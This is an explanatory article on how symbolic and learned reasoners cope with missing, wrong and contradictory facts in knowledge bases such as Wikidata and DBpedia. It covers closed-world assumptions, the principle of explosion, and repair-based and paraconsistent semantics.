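# Learned and symbolic reasoners on knowledge bases with missing and contradictory facts

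## What is a knowledge base, and what can be wrong with its facts?

A knowledge base is a collection of facts, in a form that a computer program can draw conclusions from, and general rules that apply to them. Two large public examples are Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, and DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia pages. A reasoner is a program that works out what else must be true, given what a knowledge base contains. Most reasoners use formal logic. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018), in *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to do the same work, partly because large real-world knowledge bases tend to be incomplete and contradictory, and logic-based reasoners have trouble with such data.

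### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mary, holds, apple). Mary and the apple are individuals. A class is a kind of thing, such as human, and a triple can also state that an individual belongs to a class, as in (Mary, member of, human). If you draw individuals as dots and relations as labelled arrows between them, you get a graph, which is why many papers call a knowledge base a "knowledge graph".

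The general rules and constraints make up the ontology. Keeping them apart from the particular facts has a practical point, which is that one ontology can serve any number of separate sets of facts. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz illustrate this with a very small ontology about people and the things they carry:

- Whoever holds something is human.
- Whatever someone holds is an object.
- Nothing is both a human and an object.
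- A held thing is wherever its holder is.
- Nothing is in two places at once.

To this they add two facts: Mary holds the apple, and Mary is in the kitchen.

No triple gives the apple's location, but the knowledge base entails that it is in the kitchen. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the facts and rules are all true. If Mary is in the kitchen holding the apple, and held things are always where their holders are, then the apple must be in the kitchen too.

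For simple if-then rules like these, a program can find the facts that follow by applying every rule whose conditions are met by the stated facts, adding the conclusions to those facts, and repeating until a pass adds nothing new. Here one pass is enough to add that Mary is human, that the apple is an object, and that the apple is in the kitchen. The example therefore has two specified facts, which somebody wrote down, and three inferable facts, which follow from them and the rules.

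The two constraints, that nothing can be both human and an object and that nothing can be in two places at once, rule out combinations of facts but add no new triples. This makes it possible to answer "no". For example, the apple is not human because it is an object, and Mary is not in the bedroom because she is in the kitchen.

A small set of facts can have many consequences. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz generated a set of family trees, in one of which 12 stated parent-child links among 12 people allow 4,032 inferences about who is and is not whose aunt, cousin, grandfather and so on. One missing or false link can therefore make many of these conclusions wrong or impossible to draw.

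### Queries that nothing settles

If we add a pear to the example, with no stated location and nobody holding it, the facts and rules neither entail that the pear is in the kitchen nor exclude it. Whether a reasoner should answer that the pear is in the kitchen then depends on a convention for treating facts that are not stated.

Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown": the pear may be in the kitchen or it may not. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the knowledge base does not entail counts as false, so the answer is "no". (The answer about Mary and the bedroom is "no" either way, since a constraint excludes it.)

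Which convention is suitable depends on how complete the knowledge base is. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives a company's database of employees and orders as a case where the closed-world convention is reasonable, because the company records all of them. The convention is a bad fit for a collection of facts about the world at large. The paper's example is a small entry on Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French ones. Under the closed-world convention, a reader would conclude correctly that she was not an Australian citizen, but also conclude falsely that she was not a French citizen.

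One compromise, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry and as open if it has none. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice, but it fails for Curie's citizenships, where only one of three entries is present.

### Three defects

Razniewski and colleagues imagine an ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement about the domain and no false ones. A real knowledge base can be missing some of those true triples, and it can also contain false ones. Separately, its contents can contradict one another.

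**A missing fact** is true in the domain but absent from the knowledge base. If "Mary is in the kitchen" is deleted, the reasoner can no longer derive that the apple is in the kitchen. An open-world reasoner then has no answer when asked where the apple is, and a closed-world reasoner concludes that it is not in the kitchen. An absent triple does no harm when the rules can derive it from other facts, as they could for the apple's location before the deletion. A strict test of whether a reasoner can fill gaps therefore has to remove something that the remaining facts do not entail.

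**A conflict** is a set of facts that cannot all be true under the ontology. The simplest kind is a fact and its negation, such as "Mary is in the kitchen" and "Mary is not in the kitchen". Other facts conflict only because of a constraint. Suppose someone adds that the apple is in the bedroom. No other stated fact gives the apple's location, but Mary holds the apple and is in the kitchen, so the apple is in the kitchen too. This violates the constraint that nothing is in two places.

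Three stated facts take part in that clash, and dropping any one of them removes it. The apple may not be in the bedroom, Mary may have put it down, or she may have left the kitchen. If the rules are sound, at least one of the three facts must be wrong, but logic alone cannot show which. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rules themselves may be at fault, since an ontology can contradict itself before anyone adds a fact, and that two sources that are each consistent can clash when merged. Until someone resolves the clash, a classical reasoner is unreliable even on questions unrelated to the apple, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

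**A wrong fact** is a stated fact that is false in the domain. It may or may not conflict with other facts. Suppose the knowledge base correctly states that Mary has the apple, but places her in the kitchen when she is really in the garden. These facts are consistent, so the reasoner validly concludes that the apple is in the kitchen, even though it is in the garden.

A wrong fact shows up as a conflict only if the knowledge base contains other facts that contradict it. "The apple is in the bedroom" conflicts with the rest only because the knowledge base also records who holds the apple. Deleting that triple removes the conflict, but the statement about the bedroom is still false. Missing facts can therefore hide errors, and adding a true fact can make a consistent knowledge base inconsistent. This is an improvement because it exposes the error, even though the inconsistency can stop a reasoner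 from working.

Deduction from the existing facts will not produce a missing one, so it has to come from new information or, failing that, from a guess based on similar cases. A reasoner can find a conflict without outside help, but handling it requires either choosing among the facts already present or reasoning in a way that keeps the conflict from affecting unrelated conclusions. To detect a wrong fact that causes no conflict, somebody has to compare it with another source or notice that it is improbable.

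### How common the defects are

Missing facts are the easiest to demonstrate, because some relations, such as birthplace, apply to everyone. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined 6,505,428 Wikidata entries for people as they stood on 6 August 2026. Of these, 63.86% had no birthplace, and only 38.26% had a citizenship. These figures leave out people who have no entry.

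These gaps are uneven. For every property examined, including sex or gender, birthplace, citizenship and occupation, Kronk rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.48% were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%. Some of that difference may be real, since people with Wikidata entries may well come from cities more often than others do, but it is a reason not to treat the missing facts as a random sample of all facts. Razniewski and colleagues list the ordinary reasons facts go missing: sources have gaps, some documents are inaccessible, extraction software misses some facts, and editors have limited time.

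Conflicts also number in the millions. Wikidata's ontology declares certain pairs of classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both, just as nothing in Mary's kitchen is both human and object. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) counted 9,951,333 cases of an item belonging to both classes of such a pair, counting an item once for each pair it violated. Wikidata also specifies what kind of subject and object many relations should have, and *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) counted about 6 million violations of these specifications.

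In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) collected 5,830 DBpedia triples about 1,000 randomly chosen entities and compared the type of each subject and object with the type that the relation expects. The types clashed in 1,040 triples, about 18%. One of them gives Baghdad as the occupation of Ibn al-Tilmidh, a medieval physician.

None of these numbers is a count of false facts. A type mismatch is weaker than a logical contradiction, which needs a constraint that the two types exclude each other. The fault is also often in the ontology. The DBpedia relation for a person's academic discipline officially accepts only academic journals as its subject, so the true triple that links Albert Einstein to physics fails the check. Peng and colleagues found that many of the facts that Wikidata's checks flag are valid too. For example,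 *The Mask* is the notable work of Max, the dog in the film, but the constraint doesn't allow for an individual animal.

Doğan and Patel-Schneider traced the violations they found to 14,480 root causes, meaning the most general classes that fall under two disjoint classes. Of these, 10,656 arose because Wikidata's editors had used the single entry "gene" for both a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and the physical molecule in an organism. A program that responded by deleting facts about individual genes would do a great deal of damage without correcting the mistake.

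It is sometimes unclear whether two facts conflict. DBpedia lists both Virginia and British America as George Washington's birthplace, and both can be true because Virginia was part of British America at the time. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) cites the two assertions as conflicting, but they conflict only under a rule that allows one birthplace per person and treats the two names as separate places.

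Wrong facts that cause no conflict are the hardest to count, because nothing inside the knowledge base marks them. DBpedia also gives Baghdad as Ibn al-Tilmidh's birthplace, and that triple passes the check of Andrade and colleagues because a person's birthplace should be a place and Baghdad is one. A wrong city, such as Dublin, would also have passed. In another 1,994 of their 5,830 triples, the check found no clash but could not confirm the types, because an entity's type or a relation's definition was missing. Any errors in those triples were even more likely to go unnoticed.

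Comparing a knowledge base with an outside source can reveal plausible values that may be wrong. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that Wikidata lists the elevation of Dakar as 10 metres, while a Wikipedia table lists it as 22. Ten metres is plausible for a coastal city, and no type check would flag it. One would need to know where in the city each measurement applies before calling either figure wrong.

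### Symbolic reasoners, learned reasoners and robustness

A symbolic reasoner derives its conclusions by applying formal inference rules, as when it infers the apple's location from Mary's. If the facts and rules are true, so is every conclusion, but Makni and Hendler (2019) observe in *Reflections on: Deep Learning for Noise-Tolerant RDFS Reasoning* that such programs assume their input is true. A learned reasoner is a model trained on many examples of facts and their consequences to predict whether a queried fact is true. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's network outputs a probability, and they count 50% or more as "true". It therefore answers every query, even when the knowledge base has missing or contradictory facts, where a symbolic reasoner may return "unknown" or stop. Answering every query does not make it robust, since a program that guessed at random would do the same. Kamdem Teyou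 and colleagues tie robustness to how well a reasoner answers on incomplete or inconsistent data, and here a reasoner is called robust if its answers stay correct on such data. If Mary's location is missing and the learned reasoner still places the apple in the kitchen, that is evidence of robustness only if it does better than guessing over many such cases.

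## Why do missing and contradictory facts defeat a classical reasoner?

A statement is entailed if it is true in every situation that fits the facts and rules. Logicians call such a situation a model, which is unrelated to the trained models of machine learning. Most of what goes wrong on damaged data follows from this definition. Deleting a fact lets in more models, so fewer statements hold in all of them. A contradiction leaves no models, so every statement is entailed, because there is no model in which it is false.

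### What a deletion takes away

The running example states two facts, "Mary holds the apple" and "Mary is in the kitchen", and we delete the second. Both facts are true in the domain, so the first column of answers below is also the correct one.

| Query | Both facts present | Location deleted, open world | Location deleted, closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mary human? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the apple human? | no | no | no |
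| Is Mary in the kitchen? | yes | unknown | no |
| Is the apple in the kitchen? | yes | unknown | no |
| Is Mary in the bedroom? | no | unknown | no |
| Is the apple in the bedroom? | no | unknown | no |

The reasoner can still answer who is human because those answers depend only on who holds what. All four answers about location depended on the deleted fact. This includes the two about the bedroom, because the reasoner could rule out the bedroom only when it had Mary's actual location.

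The closed-world reasoner makes two errors. It still correctly denies that Mary is in the bedroom, but only because it would now deny that she is in any location, including the garden and the hall.

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz also define a milder convention, the local closed-world assumption. It counts an unsettled triple as false only if the knowledge base entails another triple with the same relation and either the same subject or the same object. This helps in the example, because nothing has a known location after the deletion, so Mary's stays unknown. But if the knowledge base also contains "Tom is in the kitchen", which has the same relation and object as "Mary is in the kitchen", the answer about Mary becomes "no", even though Tom's being there is no evidence that she isn't.

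An open-world reasoner avoids these errors, but it can't get the deleted fact back. The reason is a property called monotonicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines roughly as follows, with Σ and Σ′ standing for sets of statements, φ for a single statement and ⊨ for "entails":

If Σ ⊨ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ.

Adding statements to Σ never removes a conclusion. Any model of the larger set makes every statement in Σ true, so it is also a model of Σ, and φ is true in every model of Σ. *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing* (2018) likewise notes that adding axioms to an ontology can add entailments but never removes them.

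Classical logic is monotonic, so deleting facts can never add a conclusion. If a tester removes a fact that the remaining facts and rules do not entail, no sound reasoner will derive it, however much computing time it has. An open-world classical reasoner therefore always scores zero on a test made up of such facts. This score follows from how the tester chose the facts and does not measure how well the reasoner was built.

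What a symbolic reasoner can infer depends on the rules as well as the facts. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues give a knowledge base with no rules, in which Bob, Paul and Ani are persons, Bob knows Paul, and Ani knows Joe. A symbolic reasoner can't infer from this that Joe is a person. Most people would guess that he is, since everyone else who knows somebody or is known by somebody is a person. If an editor added the rule that only persons can be known, the reasoner could infer that Joe is a person. Without that rule, the conclusion requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ampliative reasoning, in which the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

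The closed-world assumption is not monotonic. Deleting Mary's location leads the closed-world reasoner to a new conclusion, that the apple is not in the kitchen. The encyclopedia's example is a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. One new flight would overturn that answer, and if a clerk had accidentally deleted a real flight, the agent would give the same answer just as confidently.

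### From one contradiction to any statement

Now restore the deleted fact and add a second location, "Mary is in the bedroom". The ontology rules out being in two places at once, so the facts contradict each other. In classical logic, it takes only a few lines to get from there to a conclusion about something else entirely:

1. Mary is in the kitchen. (Stated.)
2. Mary is in the bedroom. (Stated.)
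3. Mary is not in the kitchen. (From 2, because nothing is in two places at once and the kitchen and the bedroom are different places.)
4. Mary is in the kitchen or the apple is human. (From 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
5. The apple is human. (From 3 and 4, because line 3 rules out the first part of line 4.)

The same argument works with any statement in place of "the apple is human" in lines 4 and 5, so the knowledge base entails every statement and its negation. That the apple is *not* human still follows in the ordinary way, from the fact that it is an object.

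Under the principle of explosion, a contradiction entails every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons. It adds that nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed the principle, and that it became standard only when logic took its modern mathematical form in the late nineteenth century.

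The same result follows directly from the definition of entailment, without line 4. A knowledge base entails φ unless it has a model in which φ is false. This knowledge base has no models, because Mary cannot be in two rooms in a situation where nothing is ever in two places. It therefore entails every φ, just as "everyone in the room speaks Latin" is true when the room is empty.

Nentidis and colleagues conclude that reasoning over an inconsistent knowledge graph is useless, because entailment no longer separates true assertions from false ones. A classical reasoner can derive every assertion from contradictory facts, whereas deleting facts leaves it with too few conclusions.

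Monotonicity makes this worse, because no further information can help. Suppose three reliable witnesses confirm that Mary is in the kitchen. Their reports might persuade a person to drop the bedroom fact, but adding them to the knowledge base does not change what it entails, since new statements can only rule out models and an inconsistent knowledge base has none. Someone has to remove or change a statement, or the reasoner has to stop using classical entailment.

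An ontology can also contain a contradiction that has no effect until someone adds a particular fact. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues illustrate this with a class that falls under two others that exclude each other. In Mary's world, an editor might declare that every puppet is human and also that every puppet is an object, when nothing can be both. The knowledge base is consistent and answers everything correctly as long as the data contains no puppets. The first puppet anyone enters makes it inconsistent, even though that puppet may well be real.

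Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz assume in their formal statement of the reasoning problem that the facts and rules are consistent, which avoids these difficulties. Their network learns to imitate entailment, but classical entailment is no use as a target when the facts contradict each other, because every statement then follows from them. When an experimenter adds a contradiction, the correct answer therefore has to come from the knowledge base as it was before the change.

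### What reasoning programs do with a contradiction

In practice, well-known reasoners don't print an endless list of absurd conclusions. Pellet and HermiT are two widely used reasoners for OWL, the standard language for web ontologies. The core of each performs a single operation, checking whether a knowledge base is consistent. In *Pellet*, Sirin, Parsia and colleagues explain how to reduce other questions to this check. To find out whether an individual belongs to a class, the program adds the assertion that it does not belong and looks for a contradiction.

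Suppose the query is whether the apple is an object in the original, consistent knowledge base. The program temporarily adds "the apple is not an object" and tries to build a model. Mary holds the apple, so a rule implies that it is an object, which contradicts the temporary assertion. No model exists, so the answer is yes. Now suppose the query is whether the pear from the previous section is in the kitchen. Nobody holds the pear and its location isn't stated, so the program can build one model with the pear in the kitchen and another with it elsewhere. The knowledge base therefore implies neither that the pear is in the kitchen nor that it isn't, and the answer is unknown.

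To build a model, the program starts from the stated facts and applies rules until it finds a clash or no rule can add anything. *HermiT*, by Glimm, Horrocks and colleagues, describes how the program handles a rule whose conclusion contains an "or", such as "male or female". The program picks one option, continues, and goes back to try the other if the first leads to a clash. It reports a contradiction only when every choice has failed.

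When the knowledge base places Mary in both rooms, the same procedure fails to build a model every time, whatever the temporary assertion is. If the program took each failure as a "yes" in the usual way, it would derive that the apple is an object, that it is not an object, and that it is human, which is explosion again.

It is sensible to check the knowledge base first and stop if it is inconsistent. The OWL API, a programming interface that lets other software call these reasoners, has a dedicated error message for this, documented in the University of Manchester's *InconsistentOntologyException* (2016). The error applies to the loaded ontology and everything it imports, so a mistake in someone else's file can block all queries.

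Programmers chose to make the reasoner stop when it finds an inconsistency, and users can sometimes reverse that choice. In *Evaluating WHY an ontology is inconsistent*, a thread on a Google Groups forum, a user posted code that turns off HermiT's error message. The knowledge base still has no model, so answers based on classical entailment remain worthless.

How much the stop helps depends on whether the user can find the cause. Pellet includes one debugging service that locates the clash and another that traces it to the responsible statements. HermiT gave its users less help. In *Explanation for consistency check failure?*, Fabricio (2015) asked the HermiT mailing list whether the program could explain an inconsistency. Ernesto Jimenez-Ruiz replied that a reasoner can provide little information in that situation and recommended the ontology editor Protégé for hints.

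According to Nentidis and colleagues, methods that search for the causes of a contradiction by finding every minimal set of clashing statements do not scale to large graphs. One faster method examines only the ontology and the triples that mention a given individual, so it can miss a clash when the triples are split between two names for the same individual.

By contrast, the simpler program described earlier applies if-then rules to the stated facts until a pass adds nothing new. With Mary in both rooms, it derives that Mary is human, that the apple is an object, and that the apple is in both the kitchen and the bedroom. Then it stops. It never derives "the apple is human", because each rule produces a single positive fact and none produces the "or" statement that the five-line argument depends on.

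These derivations don't use the constraints. A program can test the constraints separately and find that Mary and the apple are each in two places, and the programmer decides whether that prints a warning, halts the run or has no effect. The contradiction leads to false conclusions only about locations. If Mary is really in the kitchen, only one of the four derived facts is false.

Contradictions defeat symbolic programs that implement classical entailment in full, but not all symbolic programs. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues found that two simpler symbolic checkers kept answering on inconsistent data where Pellet and HermiT often could not. The simpler checkers avoid explosion by leaving out some of the inferences that classical logic allows, and they may still treat both sides of a contradiction as ordinary facts.

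### Errors that raise no alarm

Even a full reasoner may not detect that Mary is in two rooms. Line 3 of the argument above depends on the kitchen and the bedroom being different places. In OWL, two names may refer to the same thing, and neither Pellet nor HermiT treats them as different things by default.

OWL ontologies usually express "nothing is in two places at once" by allowing each thing at most one location. When HermiT finds two locations for Mary, it infers that they are the same place under two names and merges them. This produces a clash only if the kitchen and the bedroom have also been declared different. Otherwise HermiT reports no error, and everything in the bedroom is now in the kitchen too. Similarly, a rule of one birthplace per person would merge Virginia and British America, because George Washington's DBpedia entry lists both.

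A wrong fact can do similar damage even when naming conventions aren't involved. Suppose extraction software reverses a triple, so that the knowledge base contains "the apple holds Mary" instead of "Mary holds the apple". Under the rule that anything that holds something is human, the apple is human. Under the rules that anything held is an object and no object is human, Mary is an object and therefore not human.

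The constraint that separates humans from objects still applies, but nothing violates it because the apple and Mary each belong to exactly one class. This consistent knowledge base entails that the apple is human, a conclusion that previously required a contradiction. This time every step is valid and the program reports no problem.

Nentidis and colleagues give an example in which a reasoner detects an extraction error only if the knowledge base contains a particular axiom. Robots are equipment, nothing is both equipment and a person, and the relation "belongs to" takes equipment as its subject and a person as its object. An extraction error records that Bob, a person, belongs to Robby, a robot. It follows that Bob is equipment and Robby is a person, so each is in two classes that exclude each other, and the reasoner reports an inconsistency. Without the axiom that nothing is both equipment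 and a person, the same two false conclusions follow, but the reasoner reports no inconsistency, because under the open-world assumption Bob could be both.

False statements about types spread in much the same way. Suppose the same knowledge base lists a woman called Ada as a robot and nowhere states that she is a person. The subclass rule implies that she is equipment. If the ontology also requires every piece of equipment to have an owner, and only persons can own equipment, it follows that a person owns Ada. HermiT would add an unnamed individual to its model to represent that owner. The false triple therefore implies an owner who does not exist. The axiom that nothing can be both equipment and a person does not expose the error, because the knowledge base does not state that Ada is a person.

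A consistency check can't catch errors like these because it shows only that the facts and rules could all be true together, not that they are true.

### How far "brittle" fits

A small fault in the input can ruin a symbolic reasoner's output, so people often call these reasoners brittle, but the description is fair only for some kinds of fault.

Missing facts do not defeat a classical reasoner under the open-world assumption. Deleting Mary's location removed only the answers that depended on it.

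Contradictions can defeat classical reasoners such as Pellet and HermiT. One mistaken triple about one person can block a question about somebody in another city, leaving a service that relies on the reasoner with no answer to give its users. The failure is still useful because it shows the user that at least one statement is wrong, and good debugging tools can narrow the search to a handful of candidates.

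A reasoner cannot always warn that a knowledge base contains a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no general algorithm detects logical falsehood, so a contradiction in a sufficiently expressive language may go undetected and produce spurious answers. Pellet is guaranteed to determine whether a knowledge base is consistent only because it works with a restricted version of OWL. Sirin and colleagues note that no complete consistency checker is possible for OWL Full, the unrestricted language.

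Wrong facts that cause no conflict are arguably the most dangerous, because the reasoner keeps working as usual. Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true, so Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's claim that every conclusion of formal inference is "correct with certainty" holds only if the facts are correct. A reasoner that concludes from a reversed triple that the apple is human is still sound.

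A learned reasoner that answers every query is more convenient than one that stops at a contradiction, but users get no warning of the contradiction unless somebody runs a separate consistency check. Symbolic reasoners can also continue despite a contradiction. They can reason from repairs, which are the largest subsets of the facts that are consistent with the ontology, or use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

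## Can symbolic methods be made to tolerate contradictions and gaps?

A classical reasoner fails on contradictory facts because the full set has no model, though some of its subsets do. The most common symbolic methods for contradictory data reason from these consistent subsets and leave the stored data unchanged. *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2022) contrasts this with data cleaning, in which a program changes the data until it satisfies the constraints. Cleaning programs often use rules of thumb to choose their changes, so they can keep a false fact and delete a true one.

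### Repairs and three ways to answer

Write T for the ontology and A for the set of stated facts. A repair is a subset R of A such that:

1. R is consistent with T, and
2. adding any other fact from A to R would make it inconsistent with T.

A repair keeps as much of the data as possible without a contradiction. An inconsistent knowledge base usually has several repairs, because most conflicts can be resolved in more than one way.

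This definition of a repair assumes that the ontology is right and only the facts can be wrong. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020), in *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, say this assumption is often reasonable, but it fails for Wikidata's "gene" entry, where the error was in the classes. Nentidis and colleagues define a repair more broadly, as any consistent version of the knowledge base that differs as little as possible from the original. The user chooses how to measure the difference, and the repair may change rules as well as facts.

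For an example, take a toy ontology in which every man is a person, every woman is a person, and nobody is both a man and a woman. The data lists Alex as a man, as a woman and as left-handed. There are two repairs:

- R₁ = {Alex is a man, Alex is left-handed}
- R₂ = {Alex is a woman, Alex is left-handed}

A reasoner then needs a rule for what counts as an answer when the repairs disagree. The literature calls such a rule a semantics, and three are standard:

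- **AR** (for "ABox repair", the ABox being the set of facts): a statement holds if T and R entail it for every repair R.
- **IAR** (for "intersection of ABox repairs"): a statement holds if T and the facts common to all repairs entail it.
- **Brave**: a statement holds if T and R entail it for at least one repair R.

| Does it follow that Alex is ... | Classical logic | IAR | AR | Brave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
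| left-handed? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a person? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| a man? | yes | no | no | yes |
| a woman? | yes | no | no | yes |
| a ship? | yes | no | no | no |

"Alex is a person" follows under AR but not under IAR. Each repair contains a different fact that implies it, so it holds in every repair. IAR intersects the repairs before applying any rules, which leaves only "Alex is left-handed", and no rule derives "person" from that fact.

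Brave semantics accepts "man" and "woman" separately, but not "a man and a woman", because no single repair contains both. A user therefore can't safely combine two brave answers.

Every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every AR answer is also a brave answer. In the ORBITS paper, Bienvenu and Bourgaux treat brave answers as possible, AR answers as plausible, and IAR answers as those that rest on the most reliable facts. But this reliability is relative to the data. If Alex is really a ship that an extraction program mislabelled twice, AR still yields the answer that Alex is a person.

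These semantics also avoid the explosion from the previous section, where the facts placed Mary in both the kitchen and the bedroom. Both repairs keep "Mary holds the apple", so even IAR lets us conclude that the apple is an object and not human. AR also lets us conclude that Mary is in the kitchen or the bedroom, but neither semantics determines which.

### Choosing among repairs

Often there is a reason to trust one fact more than another. "Alex is a woman" might come from a civil register, and "Alex is a man" from a program that guesses from first names. A priority relation records such preferences between facts in the same conflict, and the preferences must not form a cycle. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020) say that the preferences can come from experts or from conflicts that people have already settled by hand. If the register has priority, only R₂ is left, and "Alex is a woman" follows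 under all three semantics.

The simplest way to set priorities is to score every fact. A program can then go through the facts from the highest score to the lowest, keeping each one that doesn't contradict those it has already kept. Ties can lead to more than one repair. Another method adds up the scores in each repair and picks the repair with the largest total, which can give a different result. Suppose a fact with score 5 conflicts with two facts that each score 3 and don't conflict with each other. The first method keeps the fact with score 5, while the second keeps the other two because their scores total 6.

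Handling contradictions gets more complicated when there are preferences between facts but no scores. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four facts, where A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. The repairs are {A, C} and {B, D}. The only preferences are for A over B and C over D.

Most people would say that {A, C} is better than {B, D}, and the "global" criterion gives the same result. It rejects a repair if, for every fact that some consistent alternative drops, the alternative adds at least one fact that is preferred to it. A is preferred to B and C is preferred to D, so the global criterion rejects {B, D}. The "Pareto" criterion rejects a repair only if some consistent alternative adds a single fact that is preferred to all the facts it drops. Neither A nor C is preferred to both B and D,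 so the Pareto criterion keeps {B, D}.

A third method, the grounded semantics, builds a set of safe facts without comparing whole repairs. Suppose a civil register gives Alex's birth year as 1950, a school list has Alex as a primary-school pupil, and a web page says that Alex is retired. Being a pupil conflicts with both of the other facts, and we trust the register over the school and the school over the web page. The method first accepts the birth year, since no equally or more trusted fact conflicts with it. This rules out "pupil", the only fact that conflicts with "retired", so the method accepts "retired" too, although it came from the least trusted source. IAR without priorities would discard all three facts because each is in a conflict.

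The grounded method can be too cautious. If two facts conflict with each other and each defeats "pupil", then "pupil" should be rejected whichever one is true, and "retired" should be reinstated. The method accepts neither of the two facts, so it doesn't reject "pupil" or reinstate "retired".

### How much work repairs take

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of answering a query by its data complexity, which is how the computation grows with the number of facts while the ontology and the query stay fixed. Repairs seem to be a problem by this measure because there can be so many of them. If 30 people each had Alex's double entry, there would be 2³⁰ repairs, or about 1.07 billion.

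IAR doesn't need to list the repairs. Except for facts that contradict the ontology on their own, a fact is in every repair exactly when it isn't part of any conflict, so the reasoner can set aside every fact in a conflict and answer the query from the rest. In DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages that underlies one profile of the OWL web standard, conflicts usually involve at most two facts, and an ordinary database query finds them.

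Brave semantics also has a shortcut, which is to find one small consistent set of facts that entails the answer. This is enough because any consistent set of facts can be extended to a repair.

AR has no such shortcut in general. A reasoner can show that a statement isn't an AR answer by finding one repair in which it fails, but showing that it is one requires ruling out every such repair. When facts take part in several conflicts, the choices about which facts to keep affect one another. Problems in which a "no" has a short proof belong to the class coNP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them, the coNP-complete problems.

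The 2020 paper by Bienvenu and Bourgaux gives these results for basic DL-Lite:

| Semantics | No priorities | Pareto criterion | Global criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| IAR | in AC⁰ | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Brave | in AC⁰ | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

AC⁰ is a class of very easy problems, well inside polynomial time. Problems in NP have short proofs for "yes" answers, while those in coNP have short proofs for "no" answers. Researchers believe that Π₂ᵖ and Σ₂ᵖ, one level up, contain still harder problems. Priorities thus make answers more informative but make IAR and brave semantics harder to compute. The grounded semantics was designed with this tradeoff in mind, and it takes only polynomial time for languages like DL-Lite.

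The ontology language also affects how hard the reasoning is. In EL⊥, another lightweight language, a conflict can involve a long chain of facts. Haak, Koopmann and colleagues (2026) note in *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* that checking whether an individual belongs to a class under brave semantics is easy in DL-Lite but NP-complete in EL⊥, when complexity is measured in the size of both the ontology and the data.

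### Working systems

A coNP-complete problem can still be manageable in practice because the worst cases may be rare. Most implementations translate the query into a problem for a general-purpose solver. This is often a SAT solver, which searches for truth values that make a logical formula true.

Take the question whether Alex is a person under AR. Let m stand for "the repair keeps 'man'" and w for "the repair keeps 'woman'". The system looks for a repair in which "person" does *not* follow, so it has to block both facts that support it. To block "man", the repair must keep "woman", and to block "woman", it must keep "man". It can't keep both, so the formula is

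w ∧ m ∧ ¬(m ∧ w).

No assignment makes this formula true, so no such repair exists and "person" is an AR answer. To check whether Alex is a man, the system only has to block "man", so the formula is w ∧ ¬(m ∧ w). Setting w to true and m to false satisfies it, so "man" is not an AR answer.

"Alex is left-handed" appears in neither formula because ORBITS includes only facts it can reach by following conflicts from the facts that support the answer. A large database with a few isolated conflicts therefore gives small formulas, and the hard cases are those where conflicts are interconnected.

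IAR and brave semantics, which are easier to compute than AR, reduce the work further. Any answer that holds under IAR also holds under AR, and any answer that fails under brave semantics also fails under AR, so a system needs the solver only for answers that hold under brave semantics but not under IAR. CQAPri (2014) uses approximations of this kind in DL-Lite, then calls a solver once for each remaining candidate answer. CAvSAT (2019) works similarly for relational databases but handles all the candidates together. ORBITS (2022) added general priority relations.

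The 2026 system by Bienvenu and colleagues is the first to implement the global criterion and the grounded semantics. In its experiments, the global criterion was considerably harder to compute than the Pareto criterion, as the theory predicts. The grounded semantics was surprisingly effective as a first pass that requires little computation.

### A logic with the value "both"

Repairs keep the usual logic but reason from less data, whereas paraconsistent logics keep all the data and change the logic. A common version has four truth values. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics*, explain these as the four things someone might have told you about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or nothing.

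In the four-valued logic, each class has two lists, one of the individuals that the evidence puts in the class and one of those it puts outside. The lists can overlap and can leave individuals out, whereas in classical logic every individual is on exactly one list.

The data contains "Alex is a man", so Alex is on the first list for "man". It also contains "Alex is a woman", and no woman is a man, so Alex is on the second list as well. "Alex is a man" and "Alex is a woman" therefore each have the value "both". "Alex is a person" is simply true, since there is evidence for it and none against. There is no evidence for or against "Alex is a ship".

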